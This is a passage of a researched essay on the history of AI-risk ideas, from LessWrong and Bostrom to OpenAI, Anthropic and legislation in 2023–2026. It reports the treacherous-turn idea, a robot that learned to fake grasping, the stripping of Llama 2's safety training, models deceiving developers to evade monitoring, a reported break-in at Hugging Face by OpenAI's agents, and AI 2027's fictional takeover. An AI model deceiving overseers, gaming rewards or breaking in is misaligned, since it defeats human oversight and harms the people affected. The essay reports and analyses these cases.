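Roko's basilisk is much like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The anthropologist Beth Singler examined this similarity in a 2018 article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, and treated such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who don't regard themselves as religious.

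In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already compared the hopes of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a new one soon, and hope to enter it in purified bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil would be machines.

Religious language about AI also circulates well beyond these writers. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, traced the sources of religious images in two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one, the model generated an announcement of the arrival of Maitreya, the future Buddha. One of the opening prompts came from a LessWrong post. But Shanahan deliberately steered the model towards such themes, so the conversations show that it can produce such images.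 They don't show that the images shape what people on LessWrong believe.

Members usually answer, correctly, that resembling a religion does not make a claim false. An astronomer who announced that a comet would hit the Earth next year would sound like a prophet, and people should still check her calculations. But the resemblance does affect how much weight a community's belief deserves as evidence. If some people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, and would come to believe one about AI whether or not it was true, then their belief, however strong, is not evidence for it, and an outsider should consider only their arguments.

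The comparison also fits hopeful views of superintelligence better than fearful ones. The writers Geraci discussed expected a kind of salvation, while by 2022 LessWrong's founder expected everyone to die.

### The pessimism of 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted what he presented as his institute's new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem in time, and that people should stop asking whether they would survive and try to improve the odds. A project that doubled the odds of survival, however low, would earn one point of dignity. Because of the date, some readers wondered if he was joking, but the rest of the post and his later writing made it clear that he was serious about the outlook.

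The point system treats very different gains as equal. Doubling the odds of survival earns one point whether the chance rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent or from 10 to about 18 per cent, but the second gain saves some eighty times as many lives on average. The system makes sense as a way to keep people working when the chances look tiny, but it would be a poor way to choose between projects if people disagreed about how bad things were.

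Yudkowsky set out his reasons in June in the 43 numbered points of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He would settle for a machine that performed one world-changing task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He doubted that anyone would meet even this standard, because engineers would have to succeed on the first try with a machine powerful enough to kill everyone, and lessons from weaker machines might not carry over. He also argued that training a system to behave well does not give it the goal its trainers had in mind. He compared this to natural selection, which favoured humans who left descendants but did not stop people from inventing contraception. A careful project could not prevent the danger by refusing to build such a machine, he argued, because a careless one would build it soon afterwards.

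Two weeks later Christiano replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI might well take power from humanity permanently, and that existing efforts to prevent this were inadequate. But he thought Yudkowsky was conflating the claim that engineers may have only one try with the first machine that could take over with the claim that they cannot learn by experiment before then. Christiano thought they could run thousands of experiments on weaker machines first. He also expected AI systems to help with safety research before they could overpower people, and he thought that many points on Yudkowsky's list showed what could go wrong without showing that it probably would.

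Suppose a design has twenty parts that must all work the first time. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole design has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰). If those experiments on weaker systems raise each part's chance to 99 per cent, the design's chance rises to about 82 per cent. Yudkowsky did not deny that people could run such experiments, but he thought that a much more capable machine would fail in new ways that the experiments could not reveal.

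Others disputed particular points. Several members of DeepMind's safety team recorded how far they agreed with each claim on the list, and their answers often differed. In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope criticised the comparison with natural selection. Evolution can only change genes, which influence a brain's later learning indirectly, while engineers adjust the trained network itself. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's example of the fifteen pictures, where several goals fit the same training.

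In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, while Yudkowsky considered disaster almost certain. Members gave both Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and Christiano's reply some of the highest scores on the site, so they were not voting for only one side. But the debate covered a limited range of views, with few prominent members arguing that the risk was well under 1 per cent.

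### A count of 884 posts

Researchers later tried to measure how the discussion changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. They collected posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, and had 884 left after cleaning the data.

The researchers first read a small sample of posts closely and found two ways of presenting the danger. Posts about what they called *abstract* risk described future disasters caused by an AI's own goals, and usually made philosophical arguments. One claimed that carrying out a randomly chosen plan that would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal would almost certainly kill everyone. Posts about *tangible* risk described how people could misuse existing systems, and relied more on experiments. One reported an experiment that removed the safety training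 from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. The two frames identify different causes and so suggest different remedies. Someone worried about misuse will want to control who can use a model, which would not help much if the model itself were the danger.

The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk, including one about tiny robots taking the Earth apart to make paperclips. A program measured how close each post was in meaning to every sentence. It then scored the post for each kind of risk, giving 70 per cent of the weight to the closest sentence and 30 per cent to the average of all 32. It assigned the post to the kind with the higher score.

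To test the program, three people classified 40 posts separately and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched 34 of the 40 answers (85 per cent). Any two of the people had initially agreed about 80 per cent of the time, so the program did about as well as could be expected. With only 40 posts, though, its true accuracy could be from about 71 to 93 per cent.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent, though most posts were still about abstract risk. A rise that large would occur by chance alone only about twice in a thousand times. Because many posts mixed the two kinds of risk, the researchers also placed each post on a scale from abstract to tangible and left out the 45 per cent that the program classified with the least confidence. On this scale, the average post moved towards tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations.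 They called this a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

The shift after GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and was no longer statistically significant in an analysis of only the clearest posts. It may not be a separate shift, because most of the posts from before GPT-4 also date from before ChatGPT. A single change in late 2022 would therefore make the two periods differ even if GPT-4 had no effect.

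The researchers concluded that the community had not split into camps, because up to 94 per cent of authors wrote about both kinds of risk. Presumably a single mixed post could count towards both, since 94 per cent of the 454 authors is about 427 people, and the program found fewer than 350 posts on tangible risk. Among the clearest posts, only 2.3 per cent of authors had written about both kinds, but this doesn't show a split either, because few people had written enough of those posts.

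The study also can't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, because the site attracted many new members in the same period who may have brought different interests. If the total number of posts grew, posts about superintelligence could have increased even as posts about misuse took up a larger share. The researchers counted only posts with certain tags and did not classify the comments, where much of the arguing happens.

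No published study appears to have extended the count past November 2023, and the two categories might not fit later events. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real event, but the danger came from the AI's own behaviour, as in the abstract posts.

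## From forums to books, funders and AI companies, 2005–2022

OpenAI's founders had read some of the same arguments as LessWrong's members long before the company released ChatGPT. From 2005 onwards, those arguments moved from the forums to a university institute and a bestselling book, and then to donors and company founders. Nick Bostrom helped spread many of them.

### A list member at Oxford

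Bostrom joined the Extropians in the 1990s as a student, and by 2001 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, writing about "existential risks", those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to institute lore, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are now hazy. One of Bostrom's first recruits was another Extropian, Anders Sandberg.

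The institute began cautiously. Sandberg (2024), an insider who admits his account is not unbiased, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and wrote a good deal about the ethics of human enhancement. Staff felt they had to produce papers that other academics would recognise as normal work. But the institute also started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

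Enthusiasts supplied very little of the early money. By Sandberg's count, Martin's school at Oxford provided 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin 20 per cent and private donors the other 20 per cent.

In 2009, Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a January 2011 conference in Oxford, where Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, was a speaker.

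### What *Superintelligence* took from the lists

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Readers of the lists and blogs would have recognised most of its main arguments from earlier versions.

| Argument | Earlier form | Bostrom's version |
|---|---|---|
| A machine could rapidly improve itself | Good's intelligence explosion; the 2008 debate | The rate of improvement is effort divided by difficulty |
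| One project could dominate | Bostrom's singleton; the 2008 debate | A project far enough ahead has a "decisive strategic advantage" |
| Good behaviour may be misleading | Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard on SL4, 2003 | The "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates until it is strong enough not to |
| A machine may achieve its goal in a terrible way | The euphoria drug and the smiley faces | "Perverse instantiation": told to make people smile, a machine paralyses their faces into grins |
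| People need a way to choose its values | Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, 2004 | One of several candidates, with objections |
| A tool might be safer than an agent | Karnofsky's post, 2012 | A powerful search for plans can be dangerous even if a person carries them out |

Bostrom openly drew on Yudkowsky's ideas, citing him repeatedly, and made some of them more exact. In his formula for takeoff, d*I*/d*t* equals "optimisation power" (the effort and skill that go into improving the machine) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). If the machine does the work itself, optimisation power grows in proportion to *I*. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant, which is the case *a* = 1 in the earlier equation for the 2008 debate. If the difficulty is instead inversely proportional to *I*, then *a* = 2 and growth is faster than exponential. The formula makes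 the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky easier to state, but it doesn't settle it, because nobody knew how the difficulty would change.

The book's tone was very different from that of the mailing lists. In 1999 Yudkowsky had been planning how to evade regulators, while Bostrom warned in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong. Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity", complaining that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He reported surveys of AI experts instead of making personal forecasts. The median estimates, which Pueyo also reports, were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The book came from a university press and had hundreds of endnotes, so professors and government advisers who would never cite SL4 could cite it.

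Some of the lists' framing carried over into Bostrom's book. Pueyo traces the book's division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to Yudkowsky's 2001 work, and objects that this division turns a political problem into a technical one. Hibbard had made much the same complaint on SL4. The complaint is only partly fair to Bostrom, who wrote about races between projects and proposed that superintelligence be built for the benefit of all humanity, but he spent far more of the book on how to control a machine than on how to control the people who own it.

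Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates praised it too. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. All three made these remarks before OpenAI existed, so they could not have tailored them to a later account of its founding.

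### DeepMind and the investor who liked chess

The links to DeepMind are older than the book. Shane Legg commented on Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2008, and in his doctoral thesis that year he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". In August 2010, he and Hassabis both gave talks at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In 2011, when he was building AI at DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer from LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

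Accounts of DeepMind's first funding rely mostly on later memories. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to interest Thiel by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) adds that the founders pitched to Thiel the next day, and quotes Hassabis recalling in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest "within the first meeting".

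Others place the introduction at a Singularity Institute event. Thiel was one of the Institute's main donors, so a party at his house around the time of the Summit would fit both accounts. The abstract of Legg's talk *From academia to industry* names Thiel and Musk as investors but mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the Summit, though abstracts leave out a great deal. It seems clear that the Institute's circle gave two unknown researchers access to a rich man when few investors would listen to talk of general AI. It is less clear that Thiel invested out of fear. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis remembered pitching a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which sounds more like Kurzweil than Yudkowsky.

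Fear did play a part in Musk's investment in DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk told Hassabis around 2012 that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, suggests that Musk's boasting about the investment may have helped interest Google's Larry Page in DeepMind, which gained a much richer owner when Google bought it.

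Google bought DeepMind for $650 million and agreed that it would not use the company's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any general AI. DeepMind's founders had turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them more personally, because Facebook refused these conditions. As the owner, however, Google kept control of the company.

### Puerto Rico and the new money

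In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico. It brought together people who had worried about superintelligence for years and leading AI researchers, many of whom had thought the subject disreputable. An open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although the attached list of research topics discussed machines beyond human control. Even people who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about nearly everything could sign the letter, as Yann LeCun did.

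A few days later Musk promised the organisers $10 million for research. That summer they gave about $7 million to 37 projects, including $1.8 million to researchers at Bostrom's institute. Ough calls Musk's gift the first major funding for AI safety. Thiel had already given the Singularity Institute more than a million dollars, but Musk's money was the first on this scale to reach many ordinary university departments.

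Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger donor. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who had sharply criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, helped decide where the money went.

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same programme | $1.2 million |
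| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | £13.3 million |

The two grants to Bostrom's institute totaled more than three times what it had received in its first decade from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors. But Sandberg reports that a large part of the second grant went unspent because the philosophy faculty could not hire people fast enough and later froze hiring. The institute closed in April 2024.

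### OpenAI: what the emails show

Metz and colleagues trace the founding of OpenAI to a quarrel between Musk and Page. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they started OpenAI that December.

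Emails made public during Musk's later dispute with OpenAI show that Altman had proposed a rival laboratory about six weeks before the quarrel at the party. On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent him a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to it. The party may still have strengthened Musk's resolve.

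Altman's reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's in *The Plan to Singularity*, except that the rival to beat was now Google instead of nanotechnology.

The public announcement in December described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and did not mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Musk told a journalist that the best defence against the misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". That would make sense if AI developed gradually and the main danger was a few people monopolising it, but it would be a poor defence if the first superintelligence could outpace everyone else's.

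Scott Alexander made this objection on Slate Star Codex within a week. Someone sent the post to Musk, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, discussed it with the other founders. He used the enthusiasts' vocabulary, writing that if there was a "hard takeoff", publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange is unusually direct evidence that a rationalist blog post reached the people running an AI company. The post may not have changed the company's policy, since Sutskever presented the idea as something they had reason to do anyway, and secrecy later also suited OpenAI commercially.

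In February 2023 Altman went much further, tweeting that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was involved in that decision, so his account is useful evidence. But he wrote the tweet more than seven years later, when Yudkowsky was one of his loudest critics, and he may have enjoyed the irony of giving him credit. In his emails from 2015, Altman named only Google.

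### From Friendly AI to alignment

As the subject reached companies and universities, its name changed. Around 2014, "Friendly AI" gave way to "alignment", the problem of making a machine's goals match what people want. Russell wrote about "value alignment" that year, and Yudkowsky's institute used "aligning" in the title of its new research agenda. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) describes the name changes as a series of retreats. He says that those who feared extinction first called their cause "AI safety", dropped the name when people with smaller worries began to use it, and later lost "alignment" in the same way. This probably explains some of the later quarrels over words. But the move to "alignment" began before most people with those smaller worries were interested, and "AI safety" remained in use alongside it.

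The subject changed more than its name did. Friendly AI had been a design problem in which someone had to work out the right goal for a machine before switching it on. By 2016 it was clear that the most capable systems would be neural networks, which learn from data and whose goals nobody writes by hand. AI practitioners also doubted there was any real science in the subject, and Sandberg recalls that his colleagues began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them.

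*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, did most to establish the new approach. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it was rewarded only for cleaning, or shut its eyes because it was rewarded for not seeing any mess. The researchers argued that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The robot that shuts its eyes has the same fault as Hibbard's smiley-face machine, but a graduate student could build such a robot and try to fix it.

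The next year Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, a second program learned to predict those choices, and the robot used the predictions as its reward. After about 900 choices, one robot could do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in code. Another was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers then added lines to the picture to make distances easier to judge.

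Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of failure in 2003. The researchers fixed it by experimenting on weak systems, much as Christiano later said people would, but they could do so only because somebody noticed the failure. A frame built around such problems made progress possible and attracted many researchers who would never have read SL4, but it was less useful for thinking about a machine that could fool everyone who checked its work.

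### Anthropic

Amodei went on to lead research at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy, a critic turned donor, announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Amodei and Christiano. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money, though the grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI's non-profit eventually received.

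The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues, and in 2021 about fifteen researchers and engineers formed Anthropic. That May, they announced $124 million in funding from investors led by Tallinn and including Moskovitz. In the announcement, they wrote of "reliable" and "steerable" systems and did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

Accounts of why they left differ. Metz and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, report that Amodei thought OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial, and that he and others tried to have Altman removed. In a 2024 interview, Amodei denied that the deal was the reason and stressed disagreement over how to build powerful AI safely and doubts about whether he could trust the company's leaders. Nobody has published emails from those months comparable to the ones about OpenAI's founding. In April 2022, Anthropic raised another $580 million,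 $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until the company collapsed that November. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

### Did the people who feared AI speed it up?

Landau-Taylor, a writer who had long known the rationalists, thinks this history is a disaster by their own standards, because they told ambitious entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and the entrepreneurs tried to build it. He cites Thiel's and Tallinn's investments in DeepMind, the Puerto Rico conference that Musk and Sutskever attended before founding OpenAI, the $30 million grant, the FTX money, and the recruiting that leaders of AI companies did at effective altruist conferences from 2015. He also rejects the idea that nobody could have known. In 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists,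 one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether their warnings might inspire people to build AI faster. Both found this entirely plausible, he writes, and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. He expects the same people to repeat the mistake with governments, which he thinks will respond to talk of an all-powerful technology by funding it for their armies.

Some of Landau-Taylor's details need correcting. Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Future of Life Institute came after the Puerto Rico conference, so it did not pay for the event. The rationalists and effective altruists were never a single coalition with a single plan. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel but detested OpenAI, and wrote in 2021 that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of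 survival". He blamed Musk, but was still agreeing with a good part of Landau-Taylor's charge.

The strongest reply is that AI would have advanced at nearly the same speed anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed how well a large neural network could recognise objects in photographs, then put their new company up for auction. DeepMind dropped out early, while Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. None of those three needed Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was valuable. In 2017 Google researchers also invented the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

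The charge holds only if the warnings led to companies that would not otherwise have existed, and if those companies did things that others would have done much later. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody would have started OpenAI without the communities' arguments, and that without OpenAI the public would have got a chatbot as good as ChatGPT a year later. On average, the communities then brought such a chatbot forward by six months. If Google, which already had a capable chatbot that it had not released, would have needed only four months, the average falls to two months. The delay is much harder to estimate than the probability, and Landau-Taylor says little about it. An estimate of the delay should also include the effect of the race that ChatGPT set off, in which companies spent far more on AI than they had planned.

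The speed-up would also have to outweigh whatever the same people achieved for safety. Training on human judgements is the hardest case, because it was safety research that also helped turn language models into popular products. Christiano argued in January 2023 that the research had brought the technology forward only slightly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that it had given people practice with a real alignment method. He was defending his own work, but the method is fairly simple and several groups were working on similar ideas.

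Landau-Taylor also doubts that a delay is worthwhile, since governments may be less competent in ten years than they are now. LessWrong readers answered that most people who want more time want it for technical research, which accumulates even when governments get worse. If they are right, his charge becomes more serious, because every month of acceleration took a month away from that research. Losing those months matters little in his view, because he does not think superintelligence is near, but it matters much more if the forecasters who now expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 are right.

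## Superintelligence in the mass media and in legislation, 2023–2026

Landau-Taylor's fear about governments could come true only if governments paid attention to these communities' arguments, and before 2023 very few did. After ChatGPT, campaigners, journalists and politicians took up arguments that had circulated on the mailing lists and LessWrong for two decades, though usually only in part. Some kept the idea of a machine with its own goals, and others kept only the word "extinction". Several legislators adopted a remedy the communities had proposed but gave their own reasons for it.

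### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people soon signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two of the four dangers the letter named, propaganda and the loss of jobs, were familiar to newspaper readers. The other two, loss of control of civilisation and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", were the communities' concerns, and a footnote cited Bostrom's book.

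The letter's long list of dangers attracted signatures but made its request hard to judge, because a six-month pause would do very little about jobs. No major laboratory paused. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose work the letter cited, objected that it drew attention to imaginary minds and away from people existing systems were already harming. They traced its outlook to longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now.

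Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine on 29 March, he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die shortly afterwards. He compared a conflict between humanity and such an AI to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. The AI, he wrote, would neither love nor hate people, who were made of atoms it could use for something else. That line, which summarises instrumental convergence, comes almost unchanged from the book chapter whose draft had annoyed Hibbard in 2006. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. On 30 March, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his forecast, and people in the briefing room laughed.

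Senators at first tended to interpret warnings about superintelligence as warnings about more familiar problems. At a hearing in May, Richard Blumenthal read Altman a sentence from Altman's 2015 blog that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it. The statement did not mention superintelligence or explain how AI might kill everyone, so people who expected engineered diseases could sign it alongside people who expected a machine to take over. But doubters also had no argument to examine. In *Existential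 Risk?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that he respected many of the signers but wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

### Bletchley Park and California

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes. A week earlier he had said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes called superintelligence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that used neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction". They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". Diplomats were now using the term "alignment", which had replaced "Friendly AI" less than ten years earlier.

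California legislators tried to turn such concerns into legal duties. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

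Hibbard had also proposed a computing threshold in 2003, but his was based on a machine's speed and Wiener's on the total computation used in training. A computer running at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach Wiener's threshold. The bill's shutdown requirement fits the argument about drives, but most of the harms in the bill were things that people might do with a model.

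Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used where mistakes could do serious damage. This objection makes sense if AI is a product like any other, since a faulty program does more harm in a hospital than in a video game. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the danger comes from capability itself, because the largest models are usually the most capable.

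A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Companies must report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. This rule addresses a danger Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about, that machines might behave well only until they are strong enough to stop doing so.

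### *AI 2027*, a bestseller and a call for a ban

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others. It presents the intelligence explosion as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, where each AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. Readers can choose between an ending in which the company keeps racing against China and everyone dies, and one in which it slows down and humanity survives, though a small group of people holds most of the power.

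Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the "race" ending, in which the AI keeps people happy with cures and wealth while "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". In mid-2030 it finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons. The story has all the classic parts: one system comes to dominate, behaves well while it is weak, and removes people because they are in the way of resources it wants. A story has to give every step a date and a cause, which makes it easy to follow but also makes the whole chain look likelier than it is. In May of that year, Vice-President JD Vance said he had read the story.

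Pinker, writing in late November 2026, remarked that the fatal year was about six weeks away, but he conflated two dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues had named 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to match people at nearly everything, with median estimates somewhat later, and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes takes place in 2030. Their forecasts have also changed twice. By late 2025 Kokotajlo said "around 2030", but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the author, that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

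Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They left out most of LessWrong's vocabulary but still argued, as Yudkowsky had to Hibbard with fifteen pictures, that trainers cannot be sure a machine's goals are the ones they rewarded. The title goes beyond that argument, as Christiano and Thorstad would both object, because uncertainty about a machine's goals does not imply that they will be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

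The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a statement that proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Superintelligence ban* lists Hinton, Wozniak, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson among the signers. The word in the title of Bostrom's book was now the name for what the statement proposed to ban. In 2023 the same organisation had set its limit at GPT-4, an existing product that many people liked. The new statement concerned something nobody had built, so a person could sign it and still want better medical software.

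Journalists also became curious about where the word "superintelligence" came from. "The AI Doomers," an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, featured Max More and Natasha Vita-More from the Extropians alongside Soares.

### Sanders goes to Berkeley

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that Congress could not understand how little it knew. In February 2026 he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont at their institute's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 4 March Sanders posted a video of his conversations in California and introduced it by asking, "Will AI become smarter than humans? If so, is humanity in danger?"

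Three weeks after the video, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of large data centres until Congress passed laws on AI. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contain much of the communities' language, nearly all of it attributed to famous scientists and businessmen. They do not name Bostrom or Yudkowsky. They quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out", Altman's 2023 call for coordination on superintelligence, the pause letter and the October statement. They also quote Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", which he made two months after recommending Bostrom's book.

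Of the ten warnings in the first half of the findings, six concern machines replacing workers, and only Hinton's is plainly about extinction. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to provide for federal review of AI products, protect workers from losing their jobs, share the industry's wealth and keep electricity bills from rising. Someone who thought superintelligence was nonsense could support nearly all of these conditions. Sanders had taken the idea of the danger from Berkeley, but he explained it as the result of billionaires deciding everyone's future, which was much closer to Hibbard's explanation.

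### A resignation on 8 September

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced that they would go further and introduce legislation to ban superintelligence itself. Sanders's office described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders also pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which gave him a recent incident to cite as well as a philosophical argument. The announcement came five days before the event that made superintelligence front-page news.

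Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. He added that AI would soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". He combined Good's self-improving machine, a race to build it and one of Omohundro's drives in a few lines, without the technical terms.

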